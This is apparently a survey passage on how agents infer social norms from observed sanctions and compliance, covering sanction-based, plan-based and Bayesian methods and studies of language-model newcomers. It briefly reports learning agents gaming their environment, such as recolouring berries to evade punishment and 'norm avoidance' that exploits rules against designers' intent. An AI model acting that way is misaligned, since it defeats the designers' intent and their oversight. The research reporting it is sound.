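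Savarimuthu and colleagues give two reasons for an agent to form its own candidate norms rather than ask for a list at the start. The list might be long and mostly irrelevant, and an agent with its own candidates is harder to mislead. The second reason is weaker because, as they acknowledge, a liar can also confirm a wrong candidate.

Obligations are harder to find than prohibitions, because the sanction follows something that an agent did not do. The same researchers' method for obligations compares punished behaviour with unpunished behaviour. Suppose an observer in a restaurant sees three customers:

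| Customer | Events | Waiter's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | Order, eat, pay, leave | Shouts |
| B | Order, eat, pay, tip, leave | None |
| C | Order, eat, pay, tip, leave | None |

The observer first finds events that regularly precede a sanction, such as paying and then leaving. It then finds customers who did the same things in the same order but were not sanctioned, and checks what else they did. Customers B and C both left a tip, so tipping becomes a candidate obligation.

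The researchers tried this in a simulated restaurant with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't and four waiters. The result depended on how many events before each sanction the observer considered. With only the last event, it proposed tipping as the only candidate norm in 5% of attempts and as one of several in another 65%. With the last five, tipping was the only candidate in 85% of attempts.

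A method that infers norms from sanctions has little evidence when nobody is punished. In one run, the waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and by step 500 every agent had dropped the norm. Punishment resumed at step 600, but it took until step 850 for all the agents to identify the norm again. Dropping the norm was reasonable here, but Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions can also disappear because everyone complies. An agent that drops the norm in that case risks a sanction as soon as it violates it, so the method works worst in societies where compliance is highest.

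### Looking for what compliant agents avoid

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a method, first presented in 2013, that learns from obedience instead. The observer needs to know the plans that agents could use to reach their goals, such as the routes on a road map. For each trip it watches, it does the following:

1. It works out which plan the agent is following, and to what goal.
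2. It marks every state the agent passes through as possibly obligatory and definitely not prohibited.
3. It generates the other plans that lead from the same start to the same goal.
4. It marks every state that appears only in those other plans as possibly prohibited.

Over many trips, the observer keeps as obligations only the states that every agent with the same task has visited. It keeps as prohibitions the states that agents could have visited but never did. Suppose travellers can fly from Aberdeen to Paris through London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and a norm forbids London:

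| Trip | Route | Possible prohibitions after the trip | Possible obligations after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | London, Dublin | Amsterdam |
| 2 | Dublin | London | None |

Two trips are enough here because the travellers happened to take both permitted routes. If the second traveller had also gone through Amsterdam, the observer would still believe that going through Amsterdam was obligatory and going through Dublin was prohibited.

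The published results are brief. In an unpublished trial on a simulated road network, Oren and Meneguzzi found that the method identified the prohibited and obligatory places when all the drivers complied. With few trips to learn from, it also produced many false obligations, though they give no error rates. They describe one kind of false prohibition that more data can't remove. If norms close the only two roads to a place, the method infers that the place itself is prohibited. This does little harm, since a compliant agent couldn't get there anyway.

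Incomplete observation is a bigger problem. Lazzarin built a test with 16 junctions and 30 one-way roads, five of them forbidden, in which the observer might see a driver's position only every second, third or fourth move. When several routes fit what it saw, the observer picks one at random. If that route includes a forbidden road, the observer lists the road as permitted and never revises this.

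A single violation has the same effect. If one traveller breaks the norm by flying through London, that permanently rules out London as a prohibited state. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose a second version, which counts how often agents avoid and visit each state and keeps a prohibition if the ratio of avoidances to visits exceeds a threshold. If 99 travellers avoid London and one doesn't, the ratio is 99 and the prohibition should remain.

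As printed, however, the procedure never counts any evidence against an obligation. The one trip through London therefore makes going there a candidate obligation. A final check discards any pair of candidates that contradict each other, so the prohibition is discarded along with the obligation. The obvious fix is to count each avoidance of London as evidence against the obligation to go there.

Even with this repair, the threshold is hard to choose. If three routes are equally popular and there is no norm, travellers avoid each route twice as often as they take it. With ten routes, they avoid each one nine times as often as they take it. The ratio means little unless the observer also considers how agents would behave without the norm.

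### Weighing compliance against violation

Cranefield and colleagues make this comparison explicit. For each candidate norm, their observer calculates the odds that the norm is in force against the hypothesis that there are no norms at all. After each observation it updates them:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if the norm holds) / P(observation if there are no norms)

Suppose a newcomer suspects that a park prohibits walking on the grass and gives the norm prior odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%. Suppose also that visitors would walk on the grass 50% of the time without the norm and 5% of the time with it.

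- A visitor who keeps off the grass multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.
- A visitor who walks on it multiplies them by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1.

If three visitors in a row keep off the grass, the odds that a norm exists become 1/9 × 1.9³ ≈ 0.76, a probability of about 43%. If a fourth visitor then walks across, the odds fall to 0.076 and the probability to about 7%. One violation lowers the odds more than three avoidances raise them, but four more avoidances would more than reverse the drop. The observer therefore never has to accept or reject a norm because of a single event.

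Sanctions enter the calculation in the same way. Suppose that visitors shout at one another after 1% of actions for reasons of their own. The meaning of the fourth visitor's walk then depends on how strictly the park enforces its norms:

| After the fourth visitor walks on the grass | Visitors punish 98% of violations | Visitors punish 20% of violations |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody shouts | 88% | 61% |
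| Nobody shouts | 0.2% | 6% |

If enforcement is strict, seeing an act punished is the strongest evidence a newcomer can get that a norm forbids it, and seeing the act go unpunished almost disproves the norm. When enforcement is lax, the absence of punishment adds little to what the newcomer learned from seeing the act.

In the full method, the observer calculates the probability of a path from the available plans, assuming that compliant agents choose at random among the plans that keep the norm and other agents choose among all plans. Avoidance is therefore weak evidence of a norm when there are many alternatives. If ten routes are equally likely and the norm forbids one of them, each trip by another route raises the odds that the norm exists by only about 11%, and it takes seven such trips to double them.

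Cranefield and colleagues use odds because ordinary probabilities would require a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, and several norms may hold at once. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019) takes a Bayesian approach to how people infer norms and reports little research on that question beyond a few simulations.

### How well the newcomer learned

The experiments used a random network of 35 places. The candidate norms required or forbade agents to visit a place, either at any time, immediately after another place, or at some point after it. Cranefield and colleagues measured how the newcomer would act on its inferred norms, since two differently worded norms can permit the same plans. Precision is the share of the newcomer's plans that complied with the true norms. Recall is the share of plans permitted by the true norms that the newcomer would allow itself.

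They compared the three methods at several rates of disobedience, giving all of them sanctions to observe. The table shows precision and then recall after 20 observations, averaged over 50 runs:

| Chance that an agent ignores the norms | Odds-based | Sanction-based | Plan-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65%, 96% | 45%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| 30% | 67%, 85% | 5%, 1% | 0%, 0% |
| 60% | 62%, 81% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
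| 100% | 57%, 74% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

The odds-based method learned quickly and coped well with agents that ignored the norms (though such agents may still comply by chance). When agents nearly always complied, its recall rose from 43% after one observation to 92% after ten. Its precision barely improved, from 63% after one observation to 65% after 20. Longer observation mainly stopped the newcomer from following restrictions that didn't exist. About a third of its plans still broke a real norm, which is a poor result for an agent that faces sanctions.

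The newcomer also adopted many norms that didn't exist, because it always took a fixed number of top-ranked candidates, usually 18, even those less likely than no norm, while the scenario contained seven norms. Some of the extra norms may have followed from real ones. Cranefield and colleagues call this policy conservative because it may rule out permitted actions. Adopting only norms that are more likely than no norm would depend on the prior odds, which the researchers set arbitrarily.

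The comparison favoured the odds-based method because the simulated agents chose their plans exactly as it assumes, and the norms came from the language that method uses to express norms. Cranefield and colleagues attribute the collapse of the rival methods to their inferring many more norms, which restricted the newcomer too much. That explanation fits the plan-based method, which inferred between 25 and 30 norms on average, but not the sanction-based method, which inferred between 6 and 17. The results are good evidence that using both compliance and violation helps, but weaker evidence of how much it helps.

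Another simplification is that the observer considers one norm at a time. If the park also prohibits littering, a shout at a litterer looks like random anger to an observer testing only the norm about grass. Testing sets of norms would avoid this, but with 35 places there are about 2,450 candidate norms, even without those about an agent's next step, and these form about 10²⁰ sets of seven. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move randomly among the possible hypotheses and spend most time on the probable ones, so a program needn't score them all.

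### What behaviour alone cannot show

If nobody walks on the grass because it is always muddy, a newcomer who assumes that visitors would cross it half the time without a norm will soon be convinced that a norm forbids it. If the newcomer knew that only 5% of visitors would cross it without a norm, each avoidance would multiply the odds of a norm by 0.95 / 0.95 = 1 and leave its belief unchanged. To tell a norm from a habit, the observer needs to know what agents would prefer to do without the norm, and their behaviour under the norm doesn't reveal this.

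Oren and Meneguzzi accept that many of the obligations their method wrongly infers may be informal conventions, or the easiest or only way to reach a goal. Avoidance is stronger evidence of a norm when it takes extra effort, as when drivers regularly take a long detour around an open road. Savarimuthu and colleagues distinguish norms from conventions by whether violations are sanctioned. A newcomer who only wants to avoid collisions can often ignore that distinction.

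An unpunished act may be permitted or may be a violation. Which is more likely depends on the enforcement rate, as the table for the park shows, and the newcomer usually doesn't know that rate either. In Cranefield and colleagues' experiments, violations had a 99% chance of being seen and a 99% chance of being punished once seen, so the results provide little evidence about societies with lax enforcement.

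Not every punishment reveals a shared norm. A visitor who hates picnics may shout at everyone who eats. The odds-based method allows for occasional unjustified punishments but treats them as independent. With the figures for strict enforcement, each shout multiplies the odds by about 98, so three shouts from the same visitor would multiply them by more than 900,000. Cranefield and colleagues suggest giving less weight to sanctions from agents that often punish trustworthy agents, but they have not tested this.

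Two different norms may also predict the same behaviour. If only two roads lead from a village to a town, a ban on the first has the same effect as an obligation to take the second. An observer can't tell the two norms apart until someone builds a third road, which only the ban would allow people to take.

Exceptions also make norms harder to infer. An observer who sees an ambulance drive through a red light will count it as a violation unless they know that emergencies suspend the norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* argues that finding the reasons that suspend a norm, and those that reinstate it, may be harder than writing down the norm itself, and proposes an algorithm to extract these reasons automatically.

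### Language models as observers

All three methods need a person to first list possible actions, plans or norms. The sanction-based method also assumes that an agent can recognise disapproval, which Savarimuthu and colleagues call a difficult problem. A language model could help with both tasks. It could infer from "Pick that up, this is a park!" that the speaker disapproves, what the speaker objects to and where the rule applies.

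Recent work uses language models for parts of this task. The second model in Salmani and Lewis's design in effect detects violations. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) concerns models that take images as well as text, which a robot would need to do to notice an angry gesture. But checking behaviour against familiar expectations is easier than identifying an unfamiliar norm, so a model that can do the first may not be able to do the second.

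A model that often misclassifies friendly shouts as angry would also weaken the evidence from sanctions. If false alarms followed 10% of actions instead of 1%, a shout after a violation would multiply the odds in the park by about 10 instead of 98.

The model's training gives it expectations about what is normal, which work like prior odds. These save time when the society resembles those in the training data, but may mislead the model elsewhere. For example, customers are expected to tip in the United States but not in New Zealand. A wrong prior does little harm if the model updates it properly. With the figures from the park, a single violation lowers prior odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a norm to slightly below 1 to 1. The greater danger is that the model ignores the log and reports a norm it learned in training. A researcher could test for this with a log from a restaurant where the waiters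 shout at customers who leave a tip.

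## Learning norms while acting under them

A member who misreads a society's norms can spread the mistake, whereas an outsider who misreads a restaurant's log doesn't change the restaurant. Suppose the newcomer to the park sees people avoiding muddy grass, mistakes this for a norm, and keeps off the grass from then on. Later arrivals see one more visitor avoiding the grass, which gives them more evidence for the supposed norm. The experiments by Cranefield and colleagues don't include this feedback loop because their newcomer only watched.

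### Norms in a Markov game

In the two small games for drivers and network links, every encounter has the same payoffs. In a Markov game, the agents also share a state, such as their positions and the number of apples left to eat. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the combined actions and chance determine the next state, and each agent gets a reward. An agent that eats an apple now changes what everyone can eat later, so it has to plan ahead.

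*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) adds norms to such a game. Its agents gather apples beside a river. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own territory and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian". Each apple adds 1 to an agent's reward, and each action subtracts 0.01.

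The norms are explicit rules of two kinds. A prohibition forbids an action that has a particular result, such as stepping onto a cell that holds an apple in another agent's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, such as a rule that a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations by combining conditions and thresholds. Many are pointless, such as "if you are facing east, don't move". A learner starts by giving each of the 68 rules a 5% probability.

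### From planned choices to beliefs

The learner then repeats four steps:

1. For each candidate norm ν, it calculates Q^ν(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect after action a in state s if ν is the only norm. Breaking a prohibition costs 1.
2. It predicts that others usually, but not always, choose the better actions: P(a | s, ν) ∝ exp(Q^ν(s, a)).
3. After seeing an action, it updates its belief in each norm separately: new P(ν) ∝ P(a | s, ν) × old P(ν).
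4. It plans its own actions to maximise its reward minus Σ P(ν) × C(ν) × v(ν), where C(ν) is the cost of breaking norm ν, and v(ν) is 1 if the agent breaks it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an apple in a neighbour's territory is worth 1 and the next-best option is worth 0.5. If a norm protects the apple, the cost of breaking it reduces the apple's value to 0. The formula then gives these probabilities:

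| | No norm | Norm in force |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the apple | 62% | 38% |
| Agent leaves it | 38% | 62% |

The learner's odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of about 1.65 each time an agent leaves the apple and fall by the same factor each time an agent takes it. To go from 5% to 95% confidence in the norm, the learner has to see agents leave such apples 12 more times than they take them. The learner knows everyone's rewards, so it can tell whether an agent leaves an apple because of a norm or because it has no interest in apples.

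The learner also assumes that all the others follow the same norms and know them for certain. This is false while the others are still learning, but it means the learner doesn't have to estimate what each agent believes and can combine evidence from everyone. If three neighbours each leave an apple at every step, the learner gets the 12 observations in four steps.

Planning for obligations is harder because they extend over time, so the agents simplify the fourth step. They normally gather apples while respecting prohibitions, and switch to meeting an obligation when something triggers it. Some agents deal with uncertainty by following only the norms they consider at least 95% probable. Others draw a new set of norms every 10 or 15 steps and follow it until the next draw. Each norm's chance of being drawn is its current probability, so these agents sometimes try out norms that they doubt.

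### Newcomers, generations and a society without norms

In the first experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. It learned most of them within 300 steps. On average, it ended up accepting 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted (about four of 13) were real.

Some of the false norms came from coincidence. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and sometimes inferred that moving was forbidden at those levels. Others came from updating each belief separately. An agent that cleans the river at 30% dirt also supports the rules about 35% and 40%, and the method cannot discount these when one rule explains all the behavior. The newcomer also missed a real norm, giving the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner an average probability of only 40%. Farmers had to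 chase a moving cleaner to pay, and the newcomer took their failures as evidence against the duty.

The second experiment tested whether norms outlive the agents who know them. Six agents, two in each role, had limited lifespans, and a novice replaced each one that died. A prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, with a death about every eight steps. The obligations died out, and did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600 steps.

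Novices had few chances to learn an obligation, since only one other agent had the same role. Redrawing the norms every ten steps made learning harder still. Suppose a cleaner is 80% sure of its duty and needs two ten-step periods to reach the river and clean it. The chance that it draws the obligation both times is 64%. Observers assume that everyone knows the norms, so they treat each abandoned trip as evidence against the duty, and the next generation believes in it less. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, newcomers read the survivors' strategies, and a written rule can last through a period when nobody has occasion to follow it.

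In the third experiment, three learners started without any established norms and came to agree on some. Each of the 68 rules initially has a 5% chance of being drawn, so an agent draws three or four at a time on average. If one agent happens to draw "don't move when facing east" and passes up apples as a result, the others begin to suspect that the rule is a norm. They then draw it more often themselves, which gives the first agent evidence for it too.

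That rule became established in 6 of the 13 runs. (The published table prints 0.46%, which is impossible with 13 runs, but 6/13 is 0.46.) A useful duty for egalitarians to clean the river emerged in 8 runs, but so did a ban on moving when the river is more than 55% dirty. The ban could do harm because each forbidden move carries a penalty of 1 and meeting an obligation earns 1, so a cleaner two steps from a river that dirty would do better not to clean it.

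### Learning from public sanctions

Oldenburg and Tan's agents comply with norms because the designers built in a penalty for breaking them. In Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues' *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), agents comply because other agents punish violations. Vinitsky and colleagues reward agents for punishing what the group punishes, which provides the incentive that *Normative Modules* (2024) considers necessary.

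Their agents can "zap" others within range. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards costs it 10 points. Every agent receives a record of each opportunity to zap, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Each agent has two neural networks:

- A classifier takes the image c that the potential punisher saw and outputs ψ(c), a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the group is to disapprove. Training minimises −log ψ(c) averaged over the zaps, plus −log(1 − ψ(c)) averaged over the occasions when nobody fired.
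- A policy network chooses actions by reinforcement learning. It gets the game's rewards, a bonus α for zapping when ψ(c) is at least 0.5, and a penalty β for zapping when it is lower. In the berry game below, α is 0.2 and β is 0.4.

The training gives zaps and non-zaps equal total weight, so a score above 0.5 means that agents punish an act more often than average, not that most agents punish it. Suppose half the agents in view are grey and half are coloured, and others zap the grey ones 3% of the time and the coloured ones 1% of the time. An ideal classifier would score grey agents at about 0.60 and coloured agents at about 0.33. Everyone would then earn a bonus for zapping grey agents and lose points for zapping coloured ones, so a slight tendency could grow into a norm. Vinitsky and colleagues observed this "bandwagon" effect.

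They tested the agents in two games. In one, 16 agents can replant berries in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more common it is. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and the other half get 2 for a green one, while all other berries are worth 1. The agents do best if they settle on one colour, but each would rather eat than plant. If they ate everything that grew, their relative earnings would be:

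| Field | Growth | Average points per berry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

In the other game, the agents must clean up one of two kinds of pollution to make apples grow, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. In both games, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and grey usually marks a free rider.

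Groups with the classifier settled on one colour or one kind of pollution more often than groups using the same learning algorithm without it. They also earned more, even after subtracting the points lost to punishment. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the other, so the gain must have come from a change in whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers, but as the table shows, blue can still be better than no norm.

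Agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than agents without a classifier but worse than agents with public records. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When it kept learning in the pollution game, earnings rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that it lost the ability to recognise violations once they became rare, much as Savarimuthu and colleagues' agents dropped a norm when the punishments stopped.

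### Data, readability and false assumptions

| | Bayesian rule learning | Classifier of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Experience needed | About 300 steps for most norms | Tens of millions of steps |
| Supplied in advance | Candidate rules, a model of the world and knowledge of others' rewards | Which acts are sanctions, and a visible sign of past behaviour |
| What the agent learns | A probability for each written rule | The weights of a neural network |
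| Reason to comply | A built-in cost | Punishment by other agents |

The difference in experience exaggerates the Bayesian method's advantage. Its learner already knows how the world works and only has to choose among 68 rules, while the other agents also have to learn to move, eat and plant. But the Bayesian method needs more computation per step and can't learn a norm that isn't among those rules.

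A list of rules is easier to inspect than a network, which has to be probed with test images. A designer could delete "don't move when facing east" from the list before the rule spread. Test images may also mislead. In an early version of the berry game, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly so that others wouldn't mistake them for free riders, and Vinitsky and colleagues changed the colour rule to stop this. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* studies a related problem, norm avoidance, in which a learner exploits the norms instead of behaving as the designer intended. It proposes supervising the learner with advisers whose arguments people can read.

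Neither study tested a society divided over its norms. Suppose two of a learner's three neighbours always leave foreign apples alone and the third always takes them. With the figures above, each round raises the odds of the norm by a factor of 1.65. After 12 rounds, the Bayesian learner would be 95% sure that its neighbours share the norm, even though one of the three ignores it. A learner that kept a separate belief for each neighbour would avoid this error but would need more observations.

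The classifier doesn't require an existing shared norm, but the bonus tends to create one. If a minority zaps grey agents while everyone else tolerates them, grey agents still get zapped more often than average, so the majority would start to earn points for zapping them too. This is useful when any common colour is better than none, but harmful when tolerance was the better norm.

### Language models as new members

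Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed language models and other newcomers in simulated cafés, shops and post offices with 50 arbitrary norms, such as forming a zigzag queue. A red cross marked each violator. After 200 steps, the newcomer had to complete new tasks without breaking the norm:

| Newcomer | Completed the task without a violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
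| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| Reinforcement learners, a million steps per norm | 8.0 to 12.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The models struggled mainly to find the norm, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually complied when told it. They learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations, and almost nothing from compliance. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that contradicted this belief, but revised it only after it was penalized itself. These results are a problem for the conjecture in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) that newcomers adopt norms by observing sanctions. Training raised a small model's success on unfamiliar norms from 0 to 13.7% at best, but the model still learned almost nothing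 from watching others.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found the opposite error, copying too much. A newcomer agent joined a group answering exam questions. The group's members replied "No response" unless the newcomer's messages followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". The newcomer couldn't learn the norm from a record of earlier discussions alone. It did better with an added component that edited its messages to match the group's, but it also copied individual members' quirks, which the group didn't enforce. When messages were limited to 200 words and the quirks included opening with a sonnet, the newcomer didn't become more selective, and its accuracy and compliance both fell sharply.

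NormGym gives a more favourable result. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The difference may be because a red cross on the violator is a much clearer signal than a refusal to reply. In both studies, the established members never learned from the newcomer, so its mistakes couldn't spread.

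### When a mistaken belief becomes a norm

Puelma Touzel treats a norm as a belief that both prescribes one's own behaviour and describes how others behave. The belief can sustain itself if the prescription is the best response to others who hold the same belief. For example, the belief "keep right, as others do" is false in a town where everyone keeps left, but if every driver held it, it would be true and nobody would gain by abandoning it. The belief that everyone limits their traffic on a shared network link can't sustain itself, because a user gains by flooding the link even when all the others limit their traffic.

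This requirement would rule out many useless norms, but a built-in penalty for violations weakens it. "Don't move when facing east" would fail the requirement if agents cared only about apples. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that a high enough penalty can make any norm stable once agents believe in it. A designer who makes agents more obedient therefore also makes their mistakes about norms last longer.

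*The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Lütz and Wardil, 2024) models how silence can lead people to mistake what others want. Nobody has asked a question yet after a confusing lecture, and the students take this as a norm against asking. Each in turn either does what they privately want or copies the group, and may later adopt their public behaviour as their private preference. Suppose a fifth of them want to ask and each copies with probability 0.8. Until somebody speaks, each student asks with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so a group of 20 stays silent 44% of the time. In the model, when copying is too common, everyone eventually loses the wish to ask, and the students' initially mistaken belief about one another becomes true.

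With less copying, private disagreement can persist behind public conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) gave 16 of 20 language-model agents a private objection to a policy. Depending on the model, 64 to 94% of the objectors didn't oppose it in public. After one agent voiced doubts, public opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o and in at most 26% for each of the other seven models. The prompts told objectors that they were in the minority and wanted to fit in, so the experiment doesn't show how agents come to think, wrongly, that they are outnumbered. Even without those instructions, 52 to 92% of objectors conformed.

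YS also asked the agents privately what they thought before the discussion. A designer could do the same to find norms that survive only because agents misjudge one another's views, and then publish the answers. This would no longer help Lütz and Wardil's students once they had stopped wanting to ask.
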